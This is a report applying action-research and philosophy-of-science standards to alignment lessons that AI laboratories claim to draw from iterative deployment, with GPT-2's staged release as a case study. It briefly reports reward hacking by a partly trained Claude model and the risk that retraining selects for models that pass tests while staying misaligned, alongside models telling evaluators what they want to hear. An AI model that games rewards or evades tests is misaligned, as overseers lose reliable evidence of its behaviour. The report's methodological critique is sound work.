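# Epistemic Standards for Learning about AI Alignment from Iterative Deployment

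## Learning from deployment and research by practitioners

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI models and using what happens in real use to guide the next model and its safeguards. OpenAI counts it among its main safety strategies, and other leading AI companies follow some version of it. The case for the practice rests partly on the claim that companies learn from it. A company releases a model, watches what people do with it, and then reports that it has learned something about alignment, meaning how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend and what is acceptable to the people it affects.

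A claim of that sort is a deployment lesson. The laboratory making it built the model, chose to release it, holds most of the records and earns money from the product. The claim may still be right, but an outsider needs more evidence than the laboratory's word. Some social scientists have been in a similar position since the 1940s. They study situations that they are also trying to improve, a method they call action research, and they have argued at length about when anyone should believe the results.

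### How a model reaches the public

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct prediction more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests.

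That tendency comes from fine-tuning, a further, much shorter round of training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of several answers to the same request they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT, an early model tuned this way, to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Developers now also use other signals, such as preferences that a model generates from written principles, or automatic grading of tasks whose results can be checked.

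Throughout this process, developers test the model by scoring it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and by measuring whether it can do dangerous things. They also pay people to attack it, which is called red teaming. Developers then tend to release the model in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), for example, separates research in contained environments from internal deployment to the company's staff and external deployment to everyone else. After release, developers monitor the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans, lists three ways to spot misuse: automatic classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activity, and manual audits of its outputs.

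A laboratory can learn something at any of these points, and it matters at which point it does. In the simplest case of learning from deployment, outside users notice something that the company's own tests missed and tell the company. In 2022, for example, OpenAI reported that some customers found InstructGPT's answers significantly less creative than those of the untuned models, a difference OpenAI had not found when it ran the models on public benchmarks.

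Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how the company's staff tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model collected credit without doing the work as intended. They partially reduced the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning. This way, they learned something real about alignment without releasing the model. So when a laboratory credits a lesson to deployment, it is fair to ask whether it could have learned the same thing more easily by testing before release.

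### The laboratories' case

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest statement of the argument. The company says it once pictured artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do), as a single moment when toy systems would give way to world-changing ones. If that were true, today's systems would be poor practice for AGI, and it would make sense to treat each of them with more caution than its capabilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld for fear of misuse, though people still dispute the lesson of that episode. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and on this view the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

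Besides continuity, OpenAI's argument rests on a premise about the limits of theory. OpenAI does not assume that it can foresee every alignment problem from principles alone, and concludes that it must test systems in the real world, in small steps, measuring as it goes. Together, the two premises make a decent argument that there is something to learn from deployment, but they do not show that a laboratory has learned it on any given occasion, or that learning it requires release to the general public. OpenAI allows for learning without public release. For models whose risks outweigh their benefits, it mentions secure test settings, constrained environments and access for trusted users only. It also calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which bears on whether lessons carry over to stronger systems.

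OpenAI gives three aims for iterative deployment: to better understand safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Only the first aim concerns what OpenAI knows. Schools and employers could adapt well to a new model, and millions of people could benefit from it, even if OpenAI were wrong about why a safeguard had worked. Wide use and a year without serious incidents are therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned anything about alignment.

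The aims are easy to confuse because the same words describe all of them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, calls iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". He explains it mostly in terms of adaptation, since society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each level of capability. He adds that the company does not intend it as its only safety strategy and that technical alignment work must also continue. OpenAI has a similar hope for its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Giving people time to adapt may be an excellent reason to release models gradually, but that reason concerns society, and a reader can accept it without accepting any particular lesson from deployment.

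Anthropic also distrusts armchair theory, but it looks for evidence mainly outside deployment. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls empirical evidence the main source of "ground truth" and attributes most of that evidence to computational experiments, meaning training and evaluating models. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. *Putting up Bumpers* describes a process in which release comes late. Developers fine-tune a model and audit it by several independent methods. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They also monitor the model after release as a secondary defence, and signs of misalignment found then can send them back to looking for a cause.

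Anthropic acknowledges that this approach is trial and error and largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. It also warns that each round of catching a fault and retraining applies a little selection pressure against the tests, so a model that finally passes after many rounds may be aligned or may be misaligned in ways the tests miss. Anthropic thinks a laboratory with a full set of excellent tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, whereas one with only two or three tests could go wrong within a handful of rounds. The number of failed attempts before a success is therefore part of the evidence, and a laboratory that reports only the success omits information readers need.

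At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity". They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be rapid in calendar time, since AI that automates research could make those inputs grow very fast. Like OpenAI, they conclude that developers can test their approach step by step and catch assumptions that fail only as capabilities rise. For severe harms, however, they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Developers can't wait for such a harm to happen before deciding how to respond, so they can learn the least from deployment about the most severe harms.

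OpenAI's recent statements also put more weight on evidence from before release. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's long-term model for this documentation is the safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. That same month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described modern AI as "grown more than designed" (Fortune, 2026) and warned against assuming that it follows human principles by default. If he is right, developers cannot infer a model's behaviour from its design and have to observe it, much as social scientists observe a town or a factory.

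### Action research

The psychologist Kurt Lewin gave the classic statement of action research in 1946. He proposed research that would lead to social action, and he insisted that it could be just as scientific as other research. The people he met who were working to improve relations between groups had plenty of goodwill, but they wanted help judging whether their interventions did any good, according to *Key Journal Article*, a blog post on Lewin's paper. infed, an education website, describes his part in a project for the American Jewish Congress that used action research to study religious and racial prejudice.

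Much like these practitioners, a laboratory's safety staff mean well, intervene constantly, and have trouble telling whether an intervention did what they hoped.

Later writers defined action research more precisely. Information systems researchers often cite the definition in Hult and Lennung's *Towards a Definition of Action Research* (1980). In their definition, action research helps solve a practical problem while expanding scientific knowledge and making the people involved more competent. These people work together in an immediate situation, feeding data back in a cycle (usually of five phases) to better understand a social situation. The method is best suited to processes of change in social systems, and everyone involved works within an ethical framework they all accept.

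*Rigorously Relevant Action Research in Information Systems* (De Vries, 2007) discusses a dispute over software development methods that closely resemble action research in being cyclical, practical and responsive to users. Critics argued that solving problems in a similar way does not make a development method a research method. De Vries agrees with them, on the view that the essence of action research is its double aim of solving practical problems and generating knowledge. The same distinction applies directly to AI. A company that ships a model, collects complaints and ships a better one has done competent product development. Whether it has also done research depends on whether it can say what it learned and how it learned it.

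There seems to be no published work that holds a frontier AI laboratory to the criteria of action research. Applying them is this report's proposal, which action researchers have not endorsed. The nearest precedents are small. The team behind a chatbot for practising Swedish did action research on its own product, and *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent* (2022) justifies the choice by saying that the method suits a researcher who belongs to the team responsible for the change. *Written by AI, Managed by AI* (2026) follows a single software project through 391 working sessions with language models. Its first author owned the project, designed the mechanism under study and evaluated the results, and the paper admits that this gave the owner a motive to see the mechanism succeed. It calls for independent validation on other projects with other owners.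 A laboratory reporting a lesson from deployment also holds all three roles, with far more money at stake.

Action research is a more lenient standard than experimental science for judging what laboratories learn from deployment, though laboratories may not claim to be doing it. OpenAI says it treats safety "as a science", but most deployment lessons would struggle to meet the standards of experimental science. There is often no comparison group, and no one can observe what would have happened if the model had not been released. Action researchers often work without such comparisons, so they have had to work out what evidence can still be expected. Where a laboratory can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare them, it should meet ordinary experimental standards.

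### Who is who in a laboratory

| Role | In action research | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Does the work under study and wants it to go better | Staff who train, release and maintain the model |
| Researcher | Designs the inquiry and draws the conclusions | Usually safety and alignment staff at the same company |
| Client | Has the problem and agrees to the terms of the study | The company's leadership; arguably also the public |
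| Participants | Live or work in the situation and help to study it | Users, and people whom the model affects without their using it |

In the classic arrangement, an outside researcher makes an agreement with a client. De Vries's criteria include who started the project, who paid for it and who had editorial control over the final report. Academic researchers were not very open about editorial control, since only two of the 30 published studies in his table have an entry for it. In an AI laboratory, the company normally starts the project, pays for it and controls the report. Its work is therefore practitioner research, in which people study their own working practice, and there is no outside researcher who might insist on publishing an unwelcome result.

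AI agents now do a growing part of the research, but OpenAI says, in a statement that Fortune quoted in September 2026, that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy". On that account, there are for now identifiable people whose beliefs should have changed if a lesson was learned from deployment.

The commercial motive fits badly with any of these roles. In April 2026 Euronews (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's, and described users boycotting ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War. When customers are that ready to switch, a company can lose them by announcing that a release exposed a failed safeguard, and it gains from announcing that it learned something reassuring. The motive can also help learning, because paying customers complain and a firm that wants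 to keep them has good reason to listen. In a 2022 document, OpenAI praised its paid service for this feedback. But OpenAI also warned in that document that models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear. Customers report what displeases them, and a fault of that kind could leave them content.

Chatbot deployment also involves far more people than the studies in De Vries's table. Many of those studies involved a single team of between five and eleven people, and the largest headcount he gives is 700, all in one organisation. A researcher could ask most of those participants in person whether the findings seemed right. *Conducting Action Research* (2011) defines action research as research in which the people under study collaborate. A leading chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Few of them know what the laboratory is trying to find out, and the laboratory has only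 usage records for most of them. One advantage of this scale is that a failure too rare to appear in any team of eleven will appear somewhere.

Action research fits AI deployment least well when it comes to the model itself. Action researchers aim to change the organisation they study, but it persists from one round to the next and its members remember what happened. An AI laboratory often replaces the model it was studying. The next model may have new pretraining data, a new fine-tuning recipe and new safeguards all at once, so if its behaviour improves, there are several possible explanations and no easy way to choose among them. Anthropic's procedure of rewinding the fine-tuning and trying again gives a much cleaner comparison, but most of that happens before release.

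Hult and Lennung had social systems in mind. A neural network is not a social system, but a model together with the people who use it is much closer to one. The criteria of action research should therefore apply most directly to lessons about how people rely on a model, misuse it or are misled by it, and less directly to lessons about how the model would behave unobserved.

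## When a lesson from deployment is post hoc

Suppose a laboratory adds a filter to its model to block requests for help with fraud. Over the next three months, reports of fraud involving the model fall by a third, and the laboratory announces that it has learned from deployment that such filters work. If reports had stayed level, it could have said that the filter kept fraud steady as the number of users grew. If they had risen, it could have said that the filter was uncovering hidden fraud. Any of these explanations might be true, but if the laboratory would have called every outcome a success, outsiders learn very little about the filter from its announcement.

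A lesson from deployment is post hoc if the laboratory fitted it to results it already knew, in a way that could have fitted other results as well. The second condition matters more, because people fit beliefs to known results all the time and are often right to. The social psychologist Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, uses the term more broadly, for any hypothesis that researchers base on their results. The narrower sense used here is an adaptation for judging AI laboratories.

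A lesson published late is not necessarily post hoc. A safety team might predict in writing in January that the filter will reduce investment fraud but not romance scams, observe both results by April, and publish in December. The lesson isn't post hoc because the April results could have refuted the January prediction. Outsiders can check this only if they can read the January note, which is one reason for the recoverability requirement that outsiders be able to trace how a study got from ideas and methods declared in advance to its findings.

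A post hoc lesson can still be true. The filter may really have cut fraud by a third. A lesson that passed a fair test can also be wrong, since fair tests sometimes give misleading results. A critic who shows that a lesson is post hoc has shown that the results provide little support for it, but has not refuted it.

HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means presenting a post hoc hypothesis as if the researcher had held it all along. Kerr objected to this concealment. A laboratory is not HARKing if it says that it noticed a pattern in its logs, had not expected it and has not yet tested it. The Embassy of Good Science's *Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)* recommends this sort of openness, which keeps the benefits of exploration without deceiving readers. The pattern is still not a tested lesson, but readers can judge how much to discount it.

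HARKing can also involve dropping hypotheses after seeing the results, without disclosing it (Rubin, 2017, *When Does HARKing Hurt?*). For example, a laboratory might have five expectations about a release and report only the two that came true.

Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Kerr listed twelve potential harms, among them that it turns chance findings into theories that are hard to get rid of. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes each one, and Mohseni, in *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, describes when the practice makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less so. Outsiders are in a worse position with AI laboratories than with psychology, because they rarely have the usage records needed to test a different explanation.

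### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to accommodate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and that John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

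Karl Popper worried about people who rescue a theory from contrary evidence. He called a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. For example, some chemists believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. After experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. An AI company's explanation is similarly ad hoc if it attributes a breach of its safeguards to unusually skilled attackers, when its only evidence of their skill is that they got through. If the company names the skill and predicts that attackers without it will fail, others can test the explanation.

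Popper also wanted the predicted result to be unknown when the theorist built the theory. Oddly, that made the strength of the evidence depend on when the result was discovered, so later philosophers, including John Worrall, asked whether the theorist had used the result to build the theory. A result is "use-novel" if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if people already knew about it. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, but on the usual account he did not use it to construct general relativity, so the anomaly still counts in the theory's favour.

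In his later work Worrall explains why a result gives a theory less support if it was used to construct that theory. A theory typically has a core claim and some free parameters, whose values the core claim leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of light and dark bands in an experiment, but the pattern supports the completed theory only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. In the fraud example, the core claim is that the filter stops fraud, and the free parameter is how much fraud it stops, which the laboratory set using the observed fall of one third. It would have used any other fall in the same way, so the figure is little evidence that the filter did anything. Fraudsters moving to a competitor's model would also explain the fall.

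John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the evidence adds no support in itself, but that people who do so usually have some other ground for the hypothesis, which does add support. Several later philosophers also treat successful prediction as a sign of something else that matters. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Anyone would rather bet on the second person's call for the hundredth flip, because that person very probably has a reliable method. Similarly, outsiders mostly want to know whether a laboratory's next safeguard will work, and correct predictions made in advance are evidence about the reliability of its method.

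Evidence can support a theory that someone built to fit it, although some philosophers have claimed that it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, in which a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores and announces it. The announced figure was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were, but a false average would not have fit them. Similarly, a laboratory that counts how many flagged conversations involved fraud builds its claim entirely from known data, and the claim is sound as a description of those conversations.

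Under Mayo's (2024) general standard, severity, there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. She applies this standard to informal problem-solving as well as to statistics, so it suits deployment, where formal experiments are often missing. In her terms, a post hoc lesson has passed a test that it could hardly have failed. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) does not count a conjecture's survival as passing a severe test if little or nothing has been done that could have refuted it.

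Searching through many measures can easily make a test impossible to fail. In a case that Mayo discusses, a study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting. It found some high correlations, as it probably would have by chance alone. If a laboratory watches twenty independent measures after a release and none has really changed, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If the laboratory reports only that measure, readers cannot tell that it checked nineteen others.

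### What a report of success is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way of calculating how far a report should move a reader's belief. Take an outsider who thinks a new safeguard has a 0.30 chance of working, and a laboratory that would report success with probability 0.9 if the safeguard works and 0.8 if it does not. (All these numbers are invented.) After a report of success, the outsider's belief should be:

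0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The report barely changes the probability that the safeguard works. Now suppose the laboratory runs a test that comes out well with probability 0.8 if the safeguard works and 0.2 if it does not, and publishes the result either way. With a prior of 0.3, a good result raises the probability that the safeguard works to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

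| | Chance of good news if the safeguard works | Chance of good news if it does not | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that nearly always favours the safeguard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Test that can fail | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The laboratory that nearly always reports success is more likely than the test to recognise a working safeguard, at 0.9 against 0.8. But it also reports success for a broken safeguard with probability 0.8, while the test passes a broken one with probability 0.2. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.125 for the report and 4 for the test. It would take twelve independent reports of success to move the outsider as far as one good test result, and reports from the same company with the same motives are hardly independent. An admission of failure from this laboratory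 is stronger evidence than a report of success, and should cut the outsider's belief that the safeguard works from 0.30 to 0.18.

Mayo (2025) objects to treating such ratios as tests because they depend only on how probable the data are under each of the two hypotheses. They ignore features of the procedure that affect how often researchers go wrong, such as continuing to collect data until the result looks good, and the defenders of the method she is answering accept this. The objection has less force here because the probabilities in the example describe what the laboratory would report, not the raw data. A laboratory that extends its monitoring until a good month arrives often reports success for broken safeguards, and the 0.8 already accounts for this habit. But outsiders don't know the real figure and have to estimate it from what they know of the laboratory's procedures.

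Mayo also distinguishes highly probable claims from well-tested ones, which matters a good deal inside a laboratory. An engineer who built the safeguard may start 90% sure that it works, and the uninformative report should make her 91% sure. The report agrees with her belief, but she has hardly tested whether the safeguard works.

### GPT-2 as a hard case

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is harder to classify than a hypothetical filter because the people involved disagree about what they were doing. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but published only a version about 8% of the full size, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It published a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one half the full size in August, and the full model in November.

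In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI presents its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 as practice for the sudden jump to AGI that it then expected. By its account, it later came to see progress as continuous and adopted iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected within days. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of it rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also feared the practical effect of OpenAI's account, which seemed to him to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone slowed down.

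The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news, impersonation, abuse and spam as the reasons for holding the model back. It doesn't mention a sudden jump, and the company expected its concerns to "grow over time". In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day of the announcement, Brundage criticised the idea that AI would be no big deal until it suddenly was one, and saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". His colleagues at OpenAI may have thought differently.

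His account is weaker on the staging. The February announcement included no schedule of larger releases. OpenAI said that it was not releasing the trained model, called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it said that people needed time to assess each model and the effects of releasing it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes it as a clarification of what had at first looked like partial release. On either reading, what happened from May onwards looks a lot like iterative deployment, with use of the smaller models informing decisions about the larger ones,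 but in February that was at most a possibility.

OpenAI's account is also partly right, because part of the purpose was rehearsal. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. A senior employee told Shevlane that publication norms had to start changing while the change still seemed like a joke, or the field would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important. But people can rehearse for gradual change as well as for a jump, and this employee expected already rapid progress to speed up. OpenAI seems to have combined a real motive, practice, with a premise that the public record from 2019 does not support.

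Even the 2025 wording seems to have changed. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI described caution "disproportionate" to its systems' apparent power and said it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the version now online, OpenAI says it "initially didn't release" the model and that "safety lessons come from" such caution. Mowshowitz thinks the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand how the model would affect the world.

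He sums up what it did as "nothing", and this outcome fits every account. OpenAI can say that the caution was outsized, and Brundage can say that a careful release went as it should. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a later reading from Clark, that people may be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Serious misuse would have been just as easy to explain. OpenAI could have said that it showed the need to learn from real use, Brundage that the stages had limited the damage, and Clark that the timing had been right after all. All of these are therefore close to post hoc as lessons about how cautiously to release a model. The dispute about motive is different because the 2019 records could have contradicted either side, and to some extent they contradict both.

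Some of the narrower lessons from 2019 hold up better. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described a study by partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. The follow-up also reported that machine-learning detectors had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, while OpenAI thought practical use would need 99.9% or more. Either measurement could have come out differently. OpenAI's finding of no malicious use so far is much weaker evidence. Anyone could download the smaller models and run them privately, so OpenAI might well have found nothing even if misuse was under way. To its credit, OpenAI said in August that misuse of the half-size model, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to release the full one.

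### Discoveries explained afterwards

A defender of the laboratories could reply that this standard would throw out a good deal of sound science. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to explain a result that existing physics could not, and some philosophers have treated it as an ad hoc rescue, but the particle exists. During the solar eclipse of 1919, two expeditions measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Two sets of results agreed with Einstein, and the astronomers threw out a third that did not because, they said, the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Popper taught people to distrust this kind of excuse. Mayo defends the astronomers, although the philosopher Robert Hudson has argued that there was good reason to question their explanation. OpenAI similarly learned that InstructGPT was weaker at creative writing from customer complaints it had not foreseen.

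The objection is right that a surprising result can be a legitimate source of ideas. If a laboratory ignored all the surprises in its logs because it had not predicted them, it would lose much of the value of deployment. But there were reasons to believe these explanations apart from the results that prompted them. Pauli's particle had other consequences, and physicists detected it directly in 1956. The mirror explanation was a claim about equipment, and whether heat had distorted the mirror's images was a separate question from whether Einstein was right.

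Applied to AI laboratories, these philosophers' arguments suggest that later testing needs to test a consequence that the laboratory did not use in framing its lesson and that would probably not appear if the lesson were false. For example, the laboratory could switch the fraud filter on for a random half of accounts. Fraud should fall only in that half if the filter works, but about equally in both halves if fraudsters have simply left for a competitor. However, fraudsters might move from filtered accounts to unfiltered ones, which would make the filter look better than it is. If leaving half the accounts unprotected would be too dangerous, the laboratory could instead predict which kinds of fraud the filter should reduce and which it should not affect, then check.

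The new evidence can be older than the lesson, because use-novelty depends on what went into the lesson. A laboratory can draw a lesson from January's logs and test it on February's long after both months have passed, provided that nobody has looked at February's logs before the test. Outsiders will want some proof of that, and a dated prediction is much easier to check than an assurance that nobody looked.

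A laboratory that finds a hole in its safeguards should patch it the same day, based on whatever explanation seems most likely. But it needs to test that explanation before relying on it for other decisions, such as removing another safeguard or releasing a stronger model.

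## What validity means in action research

An AI laboratory can't check a lesson from deployment by repeating the deployment, the way a chemist can check a result by repeating the experiment. It can repeat its analysis of old usage records, but it can't release last year's model again to the public as it was then. People have since learned what the model is good for and how to get around its safeguards, partly because the laboratory released it.

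Action researchers have the same difficulty. No two schools or companies are alike, and the researcher sets out to change the one under study, so a second study of the same place begins from a different situation. In *An assessment of the scientific merits of action research*, Susman and Evered (1978) accepted that action research fails the critical tests of positivist science, roughly science modelled on physics. They questioned whether those tests were appropriate and offered others. In a passage that De Vries quotes, they advise scepticism about positivist standards when the people under study reflect on themselves, or when the research aims to solve a problem those people helped define. Chatbot users are a fair example, since they read about the model, swap advice about it and change how they use it.

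### Five kinds of validity

Anderson and Herr (1999) proposed the best-known alternative criteria in *The new paradigm wars*, for research by teachers and other practitioners. They called each of their five criteria a kind of validity. To see how these might apply to an AI laboratory, suppose one finds in its logs that its chatbot too readily agrees with people who plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The laboratory retrains the model to explain the risks and suggest seeing a doctor, then releases the new version.

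Outcome validity is how well the results of the research match its purpose. For practitioners, that usually means solving the problem they started with. The laboratory's project has outcome validity if the retrained model supports fewer dangerous plans to stop treatment. *An ongoing discussion about validity and quality in action research* (Mat Noor, Jhee and Kamarudin, 2023) summarises a 2022 talk in which Anderson added that each round of action raises new questions. For instance, the model might start lecturing people whose doctors have told them to stop treatment.

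A study has process validity if its methods suit the problem and produce evidence that can support its conclusions. If the laboratory uses an automatic classifier to count bad conversations, and updated it between the two releases, the count may have fallen only because the new version misses more of them. Anderson regards long engagement with participants as more rigorous than a single interview. Similarly, the laboratory would learn more by following some willing users for several months, because a single conversation rarely shows whether anyone stopped taking the medicine.

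Democratic validity is the extent to which researchers work with everyone who has a stake in the problem. Here that includes patients, their relatives and their doctors, many of whom never use the chatbot. Anderson also wants the findings to fit what people in the situation know about it. Patients might point out that many of them stop taking the medicine because they can't afford it, and that a warning about the risks doesn't lower the price.

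Catalytic validity is how much the research changes its participants, deepens their understanding and moves them to act. The laboratory's engineers might have considered an overly agreeable model a minor annoyance. If they come to see it as a medical hazard and train later models differently, the project has catalytic validity. But they could have made the same changes after misreading the logs.

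Dialogic validity, the practitioner's counterpart of peer review, requires researchers to test their findings in critical discussion with others who do similar work. The laboratory could show its evidence to pharmacists and to safety researchers at a competitor, and publish their objections. Announcing the finding in a blog post would not be enough, because nobody outside the laboratory could have challenged the evidence beforehand.

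### How the criteria depend on the aim

Anderson and Herr called their criteria "tentative and in flux". Newton and Burgess (2008), in *Exploring Types of Educational Action Research*, object that this leaves researchers to decide which criteria count. Researchers could then choose the ones their project happens to meet, much as a laboratory might track twenty measures after a release and report the one that improved. If a worthless project had a 50% chance of appearing to meet each of the five criteria, independently of the others, it would appear to meet at least one about 97% of the time.

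Newton and Burgess think the aim of the research should determine which criteria take priority. They distinguish three aims: generating knowledge, improving practice, and freeing people from unjust social arrangements (emancipation). The last column of the table applies their scheme to the hypothetical laboratory.

| Aim | Primary validities | Secondary validities | What the laboratory might claim |
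|---|---|---|---|
| Generating knowledge | Outcome and process | Democratic and catalytic | People heed a warning more often if the model first asks why they want to stop |
| Improving practice | Catalytic and outcome | Process and democratic | The new model handles these conversations better |
| Emancipation | Democratic and catalytic | Process and outcome | Patients now have a real say in how the model discusses their treatment |

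The primary validities are used to judge whether a project achieved its main aim, and the secondary ones to judge whether it was action research at all, since a campaign could free people from an injustice without being research. Newton and Burgess treat dialogic validity as central to all three aims.

They wrote about schools, so extending their scheme to AI laboratories is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because a deployment lesson is by definition a claim that someone learned something, which makes it a claim to knowledge. Under their scheme, such a claim rests first on outcome and process validity.

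Laboratories can easily confuse knowledge with better practice. If a laboratory says that it learned from deployment how to protect vulnerable users, it may mean that those users are now safer, or that it knows what makes them safer. The new model might handle conversations about medicine better only because retraining made it more cautious about everything, in which case the laboratory would have a better product but be wrong about why it improved.

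If a laboratory defends one kind of claim with the criteria for another, its evidence can be good and still not support the claim. Suppose it holds workshops with 500 patients, and most of them like the new model. That is decent evidence that patients had a say, but hardly any evidence that asking people about their reasons makes them heed a warning. Newton and Burgess warn that researchers who rely on democratic validity alone can end up manipulating participants into a contrived consensus for a reform that someone had already chosen.

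They also warn against relying on outcome validity alone, because it leaves out the moral and political side of the work. Our hypothetical laboratory could eliminate every bad conversation about medicine by making the model refuse to discuss medicine. It would meet its target, but patients would lose a source of help.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of demanding a tested theory of why a fix worked when a company says only that it fixed a problem, which is a claim about practice. The company should provide such a theory when it says that it has learned something about alignment.

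Herr and Anderson's own later scheme differs from Newton and Burgess's. According to Mat Noor and colleagues, it links new knowledge to dialogic and process validity and reserves outcome validity for practical results. The disagreement may be partly about the meaning of "outcome". If a project's purpose is to answer a question, then answering it is a successful outcome in Newton and Burgess's sense, even if the practical problem remains. Herr described a group that tried to change a school's curriculum, met resistance and set up an informal after-school curriculum instead. The group did not get the change it wanted, but it presumably learned something about what the school would accept.

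Herr and Anderson's version is safer for deployment lessons, because a laboratory can most easily point to practical or commercial results, such as fewer complaints or more users, and may be tempted to count these as knowledge. Both lists include process validity, so a lesson that comes from unsound methods fails under either one.

### A school that met its targets

Newton and Burgess describe a school they knew whose teachers had instructions to use research and planning to deal with low estimation scores on a standardised mathematics exam. Estimation is the skill of working out roughly what the answer to a calculation should be. The teachers developed new ways of teaching it and tried them in class. They used the previous year's exam results as their measurement before the project and the current year's results as their measurement afterwards.

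The school met its targets. All the teachers felt included in the project and felt they had become better as a group at teaching estimation. They judged the project a success for these reasons.

The sample had fewer than ten pupils. Different pupils took the first and second exams, so the teachers had not measured any pupil's progress. Newton and Burgess accept that what the teachers reported may be true, but point out that it doesn't show the new teaching affected what pupils learned. They believe the case is fairly typical of action research in schools.

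An example with invented numbers shows how little the results could prove. Suppose eight pupils take the exam each year, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the teaching never changes. The standard deviation of each year's average is then 15/√8, or about 5.3 points, and that of the difference between two years' averages is 5.3 × √2, or about 7.5 points. The average would rise by 7.5 points or more by luck alone in roughly one year out of six. The real chance of such a rise was probably higher, because the project began in response to low scores, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever the teachers do (regression to the mean).

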